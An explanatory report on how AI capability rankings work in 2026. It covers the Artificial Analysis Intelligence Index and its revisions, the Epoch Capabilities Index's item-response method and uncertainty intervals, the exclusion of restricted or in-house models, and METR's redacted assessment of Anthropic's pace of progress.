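The top models on the real index have more similar scores than P and Q, so reversing their order takes a larger change in the weights. On 27 October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 points to 57. Opus was four percentage points better on FrontierCode 2.0, and Astra was four points better on Terminal-Bench-Science. Artificial Analysis would have had to move about 12 percent of the index's weight from the coding test to the science test to tie them. The gap was wider on the physics test, where Astra's best run scored 72 percent and Opus scored 61, so moving about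 7 percent of the weight there from HLE-Diamond would have been enough. The firm made a larger change than that in September 2026, when it cut the weight of its heaviest test, GDPval-AA, from 20 percent to 10.

### What each new version did to the order

Replacing tests can change scores much more than reweighting them. In January 2026, version 4 dropped three tests that the best models had nearly mastered: a general knowledge quiz, a set of programming puzzles and a school mathematics competition. Their replacements covered practical tasks from 44 occupations, factual knowledge and research physics. The top score fell from 73 to about 50. VentureBeat described the drop as intended to leave room for improvement. The table compares the same models before and after four revisions.

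| Revision | Scores before | Scores after |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3 to 4.0, January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro 73, GPT-5.2 73, Claude Opus 4.5 70 | GPT-5.2 50, Claude Opus 4.5 49, Gemini 3 Pro 48 |
| Version 4.0 to 4.1, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 61, GPT-5.5 60, Gemini 3.1 Pro 57 | Claude Opus 4.8 56, GPT-5.5 55, Gemini 3.1 Pro 46 |
| Version 4.1.1 to 4.3, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 66, GPT-6 Astra 61 | Claude Fable 5.1 53, GPT-6 Astra 53 |
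| Version 4.3 to 5.0, October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra 53, Gemini 4 Argon 53, GPT-6.1 Sol 52 | GPT-6 Astra 57, GPT-6.1 Sol 55, Gemini 4 Argon 50 |

The January figures come from Aigazine and from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the ranking as of 7 June, and Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the new scores on 16 June.

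Google's models lost ground in all three revisions where the table includes one. Gemini 3 Pro fell from joint first to third of the three. In June, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 11 points while its two rivals lost five each, after Artificial Analysis gave more weight to tasks that models carry out as agents. Gemini 4 Argon was level with GPT-6 Astra at its launch on 30 September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), but was seven points behind four weeks later. Google's models probably lost ground because the newer tests require more independent work with tools, and Artificial Analysis says Google had historically underperformed with coding agents.

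The September revision was the most awkward for the firm. At its launch, GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth with 61 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. On 4 September the firm released version 4.2, which put Astra four points above GPT-5.6 Sol. In version 4.3, released within days, Astra tied with Fable 5.1 for first place, although Astra's score had dropped to 53. The two versions added four tests to the index, and Astra scored highest on three of them.

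Artificial Analysis said it had been building parts of version 5 for months, had held them back to keep the index stable during big launches, and released some early because the frontier was moving so fast. In announcing version 4.3, it added that each change stood on its own merits. The dates fit this explanation, but they also fit the suspicion that the firm adjusted the index to match the new model's reputation. The new tests were harder and more of them were private, which are good reasons to prefer them whoever wins. However, the firm had already seen the results when it chose the timing, and a fixed timetable for revisions would have avoided the suspicion.

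October's revision also changed how far open-weight models seemed to lag. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were still unreleased, went from three points behind the leader to 12, although neither model had changed.

### Scores on a fixed scale

Because of these revisions, the index can't show how fast AI is improving. The top score was 69 in August 2025 and 61 about a year later. The blogger datamager tried to correct for this by putting four periods of the index on one scale, using old leaderboards from the Internet Archive.

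Datamager used item response theory, which estimates the models' ability and the tests' difficulty together, so low scores on a new test count as evidence of a hard test rather than weaker models. Datamager set OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, at 1,200 points. On this scale GPT-5 scored 1,571 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,900, a gain of 329 points, while the published top score fell by eight points.

Datamager also estimated that a change of version moved the published scores by about 30 percent on average, and by up to 50 percent for one model. When datamager retested older models with the new tests, their scores on the fixed scale stayed within 1 percent. This stability is partly built in, because the method freezes each model's score once it has one. Datamager hasn't published the code, and the data are Artificial Analysis' own test results, so any flaw in them carries over to the fixed scale.

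The replay included a forecast of when each test would become saturated. Terminal-Bench 2.1 was forecast to saturate around October 2026, and Artificial Analysis replaced it in September. SciCode and τ³-Banking were forecast to last beyond 2028, but the firm had removed both from the index by the end of October. Saturation therefore explains only some of the replacements. The firm also replaces working tests with ones it considers more realistic or harder to train for.

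Artificial Analysis introduced its own fixed scale, the Progress Index, with version 5 in October 2026. It too uses item response theory, so that the firm can compare models released years apart. Artificial Analysis still uses the Intelligence Index to measure current models, and uses the Progress Index for the charts over time in its *AI Trends*.

Even with a fixed scale, someone must choose which tests to include. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a similar scale to study what customers pay for a given level of quality. Removing the benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data left the order of the models almost unchanged, with a match of 0.998 where 1 would be perfect. The distances between models changed much more, which shifted the estimated yearly fall in prices by 0.49 log points, against a main estimate of 0.73 log points (about 52 percent). A broad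 ranking of many models is therefore less sensitive to the choice of tests than the gaps between them are, though the order at the very top, where a point or two separates the leaders, is sensitive too.

### The standings in late 2026

The lead changed twice within two weeks of the launch of version 5. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 on 27 October, and Gemini 4 Carbon, still on restricted release, passed it by one point the next day. By 10 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led. After Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, the leading models stood as follows.

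| Model | Developer | Score | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 61 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 | 6 |

Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks and contributes 15 points to the index, so each task is worth about 0.2 points. Astra's one-point lead over Neon is equivalent to about five of those tasks, and Fable's three-point lead over Astra to 14, a fifth of the test. Small corrections to the index can also change a score by a point. Opus 5.5 and Carbon each gained a point between late October and mid-November, probably because version 5.0.1 regraded the physics answers, while the older GPT-6 Astra stayed at 57.

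Other composites put other models first. GPT-6.2 Astra leads the SemiAnalysis benchmark, which was designed to cover only fields where frontier models matter most and so leaves out others, such as government and real estate. LiveBench 2.0 consists mainly of agent tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic* that Neon came first on it with 87.4 percent and the other two tied at 84.9. Each of the three developers could cite a composite score that puts it in the lead.

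Fable's score also depends on how testers treat refusals. Anthropic's safeguards block some requests to Fable models, and a weaker Claude model answers instead. The index counts those answers. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the first Fable model ranked at or near the top in June 2026 when the weaker model's answers counted, but dropped significantly when testers scored refusals as failures.

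Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers, makes a larger difference than any of this. The standings use each model's highest-scoring setting. Opus 5.5 scored 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, a 23-point gap that is almost four times the distance from first to fifth place in the table. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) judged Fable 5.2 worthwhile only at high effort, and less efficient than its rivals at medium and low effort.

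The settings aren't equivalent across developers either. Neon has a top setting, "xhigh", that Carbon lacks, and at the "high" setting they share, Neon only matches Carbon. More effort can even lower scores. Artificial Analysis found that Neon scored 33.4 percent on GDP.pdf at high effort and 28.0 percent at xhigh.

The index score excludes cost, but Artificial Analysis publishes the average cost per task beside it. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists that model at $26.54 and 44 minutes per task. Neon costs $6.44 and takes about 21 minutes. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's smaller model, scores 57 for a little under a dollar per task. Fable scores eight points higher than Sol but costs about 28 times as much, which might be reasonable for a difficult research problem but not for sorting invoices.

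OpenAI probably leads if cost is taken into account. On 17 November Artificial Analysis drew up a cost frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both score and price per task. Most were OpenAI's, and the rest came from Anthropic and Meta. Google had none, although Carbon was third by score at the time.

The cost per task also depends on the version of the index. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $7.63 per task under version 4.3 and $13.04 under version 5, because the new tests required more work.

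## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one scale fitted across many tests

While Artificial Analysis drops saturated tests from its index, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, keeps them and statistically links them to newer ones. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale covering models from Meta's LLaMA family of early 2023 to the frontier models of late 2026.

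Benchmarks usually saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, and testers run each model on only some of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks when they set out the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. That was about a fifth of the 6,802 scores a full table would have held.

Three mathematics tests in Epoch's data show how the index compares models with missing scores. LLaMA-7B, from February 2023, scored 11 percent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. GPT-4 scored 92 percent on GSM8K but 1 percent on a mock version of the AIME, a competition for strong school students. GPT-5 scored 87 percent on the mock AIME and 25 percent on the harder FrontierMath. LLaMA-7B and GPT-5 share none of these tests, but GPT-4 shares one with each and so connects them, much as shared opponents connect models on Arena.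 A plain average would be misleading because it would treat the tests as equally hard, giving GPT-5 56 percent and GPT-4 about 47.

### One curve for each benchmark

Epoch uses item response theory, the method that datamager applied to the Artificial Analysis index. Examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers, and *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes it as an alternative to older test theory that puts difficulty at the centre. Epoch applies it to whole benchmarks. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

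performance = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as a measure of how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability brings most of them within reach.

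Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning programs for unusual data, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above both. Its predicted score is σ(0.08 × 4.6) = σ(0.37), or 59 percent, on WeirdML and σ(0.21 × 4.6) = σ(0.97), or 72 percent, on ARC-AGI.

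| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

On a steep benchmark, scores rise quickly over a short stretch of the scale and then level off near 100 percent. By the same formula, a model at 166 should score about 99 percent on ARC-AGI and a model at 174 nearly 100, so the benchmark barely distinguishes them. On WeirdML, the same two models should score 84 and 91 percent.

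The slopes also determine how much each test counts, which Artificial Analysis decides by hand. Suppose two invented models both average 61 percent on this pair of tests. Model X scores 72 percent on ARC-AGI and 50 percent on WeirdML, and model Y has those scores reversed. A least-squares fit to those scores alone would put X at about 149 and Y at about 147, because 72 percent on ARC-AGI, the steeper test, is stronger evidence of being above 145.4. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, warns that readers easily misinterpret such results if they aren't told that equal accuracy can yield unequal ability.

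### Two anchors and a cloud of estimates

As with Arena's scores, only gaps enter the formula, so adding ten points to every model and every benchmark changes no prediction. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes changes nothing either. Epoch therefore has to choose where the scale sits and how large a point is, and it does this by fixing two models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. If c is a model's capability in the raw units of the fit, then

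ECI = 130 + 20 × (c − c_Sonnet) / (c_GPT-5 − c_Sonnet).

Ho and colleagues' raw figures were 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.51 for OpenAI's o3 and 2.65 for GPT-5. The formula gives o3 a score of 130 + 20 × 0.70 / 0.84, or about 147, and Epoch's September 2026 data also gave it about 147. Unlike the Intelligence Index, the scale has no maximum.

Ho and colleagues estimated C, D and α by least squares, which finds the single set of values that brings the curves closest to the observed scores. By mid-November 2026 Epoch had replaced this with a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each number. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, writes that Epoch made the change to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and to compare models directly.

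The Bayesian fit starts from loose assumptions, such as that a model's raw capability could lie anywhere from −50 to 50. The computer then draws thousands of sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, drawing more often those that would make the observed scores likely. A model's ECI is its average capability over these draws, and its 90 percent credible interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent of the values. To compare two models, one can count the draws in which the first is ahead.

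A real score never falls exactly on its curve, so the fit gives each benchmark its own noise level, s. If the expected score is μ, the typical distance between the actual and expected scores is

standard deviation = 2s√(μ(1 − μ)).

This equals s at an expected score of 50 percent and falls to 0.6 s at 90 percent. The fit therefore gives more weight to a gap between actual and expected scores near the top of a benchmark than to an equally large gap in the middle.

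The anchors are fixed at 130 and 150 in every draw, so they have no uncertainty of their own. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them, and the intervals are wider the further a model is from the anchors. In the September data, GPT-5.1 scored almost the same as the GPT-5 anchor, and its interval extended little more than a point either way. Claude Fable 5 scored twelve points above that anchor, and its interval extended about 3.2 points either way.

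### How well the curves fit

Ho and colleagues tested whether their curves reproduced the scores used to fit them. On average, the curves accounted for 71 percent of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.71) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. They also compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long those tasks take people. The estimates accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizons, compared with a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks. On this evidence, a pooled score is a better guide to a model's abilities on long tasks than a typical single benchmark.

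The link to time horizons also helps interpret the points. In Ho and colleagues' figures, a doubling of the time horizon corresponds to 0.19 raw units, or roughly 4.5 points on today's scale. When it launched the index, Epoch AI gave a similar rule of thumb of about five points per doubling.

Ho and colleagues concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were within a year of each other, and more likely a few months. The ten best models, which included models from all three developers, lay within about 0.2 units of each other. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so 0.2 units is equivalent to a little over four months of progress. Anthropic looked weaker. Claude Opus 4, its best model in the paper's table of examples, was 0.39 units behind GPT-5, or about eight months of progress, although Anthropic had released it less than three months before GPT-5.

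Google DeepMind paid for the paper, and two of its five authors worked there. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the index itself as an independent product that builds on the research. The funding did not produce a ranking that favoured Google, since GPT-5 came first. Epoch has also published the code. Any influence from a sponsor would matter most in the choice of benchmarks, because a developer gains when the index includes tests its models are unusually good at.

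### Rankings with error bars

Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 include an interval for every model except the anchors. These intervals predate the Bayesian fit. Epoch AI obtained them by refitting the index to 500 randomly resampled versions of its data. The table shows each developer's highest-ranked model.

| Developer | Model | ECI | 90% interval | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
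| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 0.8 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 | 5.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 | 5.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 | 6.1 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 | 7.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 | 7.3 |
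| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 150.2–154.0 | 10.5 |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 139.7–145.3 | 20.0 |

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was far smaller than the uncertainty in their scores. If the errors in the two models' scores are independent and follow bell curves, there is about a 60 percent chance that Fable 5 was really ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were also within 1.4 points of the top. The order of the six developers from Moonshot AI to Meta was nearly as uncertain, since only 2.2 points separated them.

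The gap between these two groups was probably real, even though Kimi K3's interval just overlaps Fable 5's. For Kimi K3 to be ahead, its true score would have to be near the top of its interval and Fable 5's near the bottom. On the same bell-curve assumption, Fable 5 had about a 98 percent chance of being ahead. Epoch has converted such gaps into months to estimate how far Chinese and open-weight models lag.

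Since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year. Fable 5's uncertainty of 3.2 points either way therefore equals nearly three months of progress. New models often take the lead sooner than that, so the index shows with some confidence which models are in the leading group, but often not which one is first.

The standings have since moved twice. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went ahead with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A two-point lead is again smaller than the uncertainty that Epoch had found for models in that range. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported. Fable 5.2 and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra then held the top two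 places, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Fable 5.2's eight-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is much more likely to be real than the summer's gaps. But models this far above the GPT-5 anchor have wide intervals, and Epoch refits the whole index when new data arrive, so part of the difference between a September score and a November one may come from the refit. The record was also unusually high for its date. Epoch's trend from the summer pointed to about 168 in mid-November, with a 90 percent range of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record-setting model.

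### Whether capability is one number

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are each ahead of the other in one subject, whereas a model with a higher C would be expected to do better on every benchmark if capability were a single quantity. Lee reports separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, which Epoch scales so that a mathematics score of 170 means the results expected of a model with a general ECI of 170. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was behind Fable 5.1's 167. Astra's two-point lead on the general index is smaller than the six-point gap between its own two subject scores, so which model ranks higher overall depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the index contains.

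Benchmarks mostly rank models similarly, which supports using a single scale. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they have in common. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories. The small difference suggests that whatever makes a model good at mathematics also tends to make it good at coding.

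However, much of the agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Across a whole school, vocabulary and running speed are correlated because older children are better at both, but the correlation largely disappears within one class. Similarly, METR's tests cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would put those two in the same order. Epoch acknowledges this problem and adds that some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common. A correlation of 0.73 across years of progress supports using the index to measure the speed of that progress, but is weaker support for using it to rank five models released in the same autumn.

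Ho and colleagues looked for specialisation in their residuals, the differences between actual scores and those the curves predict. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers called this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*, a May 2026 post by the statistician who now manages the index, strengthened the evidence about Anthropic. It reports that Claude models systematically do better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than their general scores suggest.

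In 2026 an outside team rebuilt the index with four abilities. It wanted to place people on the same scale as models, and a single scale made this impossible. Most people solve abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI almost perfectly but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single C would have to be higher for people than for models on one test and lower on the other. The team's version gives each test-taker four capabilities and each benchmark four weights:

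performance = σ(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + a₃C₃ + a₄C₄ − D).

For multiple-choice tests, the team raised the bottom of the curve to the score expected from guessing. The team added the abilities together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. It named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, agent work, and the question-answering of older tests. Frontier models were ahead of every group of people on scientific knowledge, but human experts still led on abstract reasoning.

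The four-ability version predicted scores that the team had held back far better than a one-ability version did, which is good evidence that one number is too few. The evidence that four is the right number is weaker. The team had filled only 6 percent of its table of scores, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until it added the assumptions that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of ten runs placed some of the human groups differently. A three-ability version never gave consistent results. Epoch's single number loses information, but it needs far fewer assumptions to produce a stable ranking.

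### Objections to the method

Item response theory has its own critics, including Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, whose paper *Can we trust item response theory for AI evaluation?* (July 2026) is cited in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence on AI progress. One difficulty, noted in *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), is that the theory describes single questions, while Epoch's data are totals for whole benchmarks. The fit therefore treats two models that score 50 percent on the same benchmark the same, even if one solved the easy half and the other solved a scattered half that included the hardest problems.

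Perfect scores cause a more technical problem. The S-shaped curve never quite reaches 100 percent, so Epoch's computer changes any score above 99.9 percent to 99.9 before it fits the model. The cut-off is arbitrary, and Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected to it in November. The formula shows why it could matter. Read backwards, it gives the capability that a score p implies:

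C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α.

A WeirdML score of 99.9 percent would by itself imply a capability of about 232, and a score of 99 percent about 203. In the full fit, a model's other scores also affect its ECI, so the difference is much smaller than 29 points. But perfect scores are most common among the strongest models, whose order people care about.

Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest tests. Few models have done well on these tests yet, so most of the data lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where scores are a poor guide to how far away the middle is.

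The distances between scores are also disputed. Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability*, a forum post, argues that no measure of AI has a natural unit, and compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The logistic curve makes the steps equal by assumption. This objection doesn't affect the models' order, but it does affect claims that progress has sped up or that one developer's lead has doubled.

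No statistical method can repair misleading scores. Some of Epoch's data come from developers, who may publish only their best results. Epoch counters this by running its own tests and by collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which also publish unfavorable results. Training aimed at particular benchmarks is harder to correct for. Epoch AI warns that developers can raise their scores this way without a matching gain in general ability, and that open-weight developers seem to do it more aggressively. If so, the index understates the gap between open-weight and closed models, and Kimi K3's third place among developers in September may be too high.

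The index is also a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular job. Hong tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Finally, Epoch ranks only models with at least four informative benchmark scores, meaning scores between 10 and 90 percent. This excludes most of the models that developers keep in-house, although Anthropic calculates a version of the index internally.

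## Models that public rankings leave out

A ranking also depends on which models it admits. Arena's and Epoch's rules favour models that outsiders can use, but Artificial Analysis has ranked at least one model that only selected customers could use. In late October 2026, this difference determined whether Google or Anthropic ranked first.

### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was still on restricted release when it passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by one point on the Intelligence Index. If the index had left out restricted models, Google's top entry would have been Gemini 4 Argon, eight points behind Anthropic's.

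Carbon is relevant to someone who wants to know what Google can build, but not to a company choosing a model that week, which probably couldn't get access. A developer that restricts a launch also avoids the cost of running the model for millions of people, so it may be able to enter a larger model than it could afford to sell widely.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model for cybersecurity, on 7 April 2026. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the company gave the model only to a few major technology companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to limit the risks of broad access.

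Most outsiders therefore had to rely on other people's tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had access, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a step up over earlier frontier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a special version of the Epoch index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, meaning the trend line would have reached its score seven months later. The 90 percent interval was 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on wider release, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

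On these figures, Anthropic led OpenAI in this field by about four months, although the intervals overlap and the true lead could be much smaller. On the Intelligence Index, by contrast, Anthropic was only one point ahead of OpenAI in early June.

According to Epoch AI, some commentators judged GPT-5.5 to be as good as Mythos Preview partly because the name "Mythos Preview" covered two versions of the model. Some testers had used an early internal version that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. Several benchmarks in the first comparisons were also nearly saturated. Newer ones showed a clear gap, including ExploitGym, in which models try to turn 898 known software flaws into working attacks.

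The evidence on finding new flaws was weaker, because no unsaturated benchmark measured that skill. Epoch AI looked instead at the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations, which was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free API use, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more. In curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in attacking known flaws, but that its advantage in finding new ones on a fixed budget was unclear.

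### Models that stay in-house

Some models aren't available even to selected customers. In December 2026 Kaplan published charts of Anthropic's progress that included three internal models, from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that none had been released by 5 December and that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. A similar chart from OpenAI ends with an unreleased model from November.

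Outsiders know of other unreleased models only through their results. The Quantum Insider reported in November that the startup Physical Superintelligence had used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. Later that month Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography from an internal Claude model. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

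Such results are hard to use in a ranking, because a proof is a single success and outsiders usually don't know how many attempts or how much computing power it took. The joint statement does suggest that neither company was far ahead of the other in cryptography, since both found weaknesses at about the same time.

### How holding a model back hides a lead

Take two invented developers, A and B. Developer A finishes a model on 1 March, holds it for four months and releases it on 1 July. Developer B finishes an equally good model on 1 August and releases it the same day. Anyone comparing release dates sees A one month ahead, but A was in fact five months ahead. In general,

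real lead = public lead + (A's holding time − B's holding time),

which here gives 1 + (4 − 0) = 5 months. If B had finished on 1 June instead, public rankings would have shown B leading by a month while A was really three months ahead.

A developer that withholds a model for safety looks less advanced in public rankings than it is. This biases comparisons of these rankings with safety grades towards finding that less cautious developers lead. The bias disappears if all developers withhold their models for the same length of time. A long delay doesn't prove caution, because a developer may also be short of computing power or want to keep its best model for its own research.

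At the recent pace of Epoch's index, a four-month delay in releasing a model is equivalent to about 4.7 points, nearly six times Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in September 2026. The oldest of the three models in Kaplan's charts had already been in-house for at least three months.

### Anthropic's private index

Anthropic scores its unreleased models on its own extension of the Epoch index, often called the AECI. The extension covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the company's evaluations. Anthropic publishes the results only as a chart, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant, relies on values read off the plot.

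The private scores can't be compared with Epoch's public ones because few models from other developers have been run on Anthropic's internal tests, so there are few links between the two sets of data. An error in one link shifts every Claude model relative to its rivals. Suppose the only link were one Claude model's score on a benchmark as shallow as WeirdML, where a point of capability adds about two percentage points in the middle of the curve. If that score were five percentage points too high, every Claude model would gain about 2.5 points on its rivals, three times Anthropic's September lead over OpenAI.

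The private index is better suited to measuring how fast Anthropic's own models improve. If it converts each Epoch score C to aC + b, the yearly gains before and after any date are both multiplied by a, so their ratio, which outside evaluators used, stays the same.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace

The independent evaluator METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, staffing and training, including [scores for unreleased models]. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

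METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a speedup close to 1.3 or 3 times. On the private index, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

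Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a pattern of one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that account hard to defend. A public ranking can therefore understate how fast a developer is improving as well as its lead.

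When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR studied only Anthropic from the inside, so its finding doesn't show that Anthropic was speeding up more than OpenAI or Google.

Readers can't check the central finding for themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic explained that the information could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe:

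- key intermediate measures of progress
- estimates of algorithmic progress
- details of bottlenecks and forecasts

Anthropic also planned a check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but dropped it before METR had reached a conclusion. Yet Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists this allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track.

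Anthropic had already given the public a more reassuring account than it gave METR. Its August risk report put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

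The assessment has been influential despite the redactions. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called it the biggest single reason they now expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027. Their forecast therefore relies heavily on evidence that neither they nor their readers can examine.

### Training compute as a substitute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, seems to avoid these problems. It has no maximum, doesn't depend on the choice of tests, and applies equally to released and unreleased models. California law uses it to define a frontier model.

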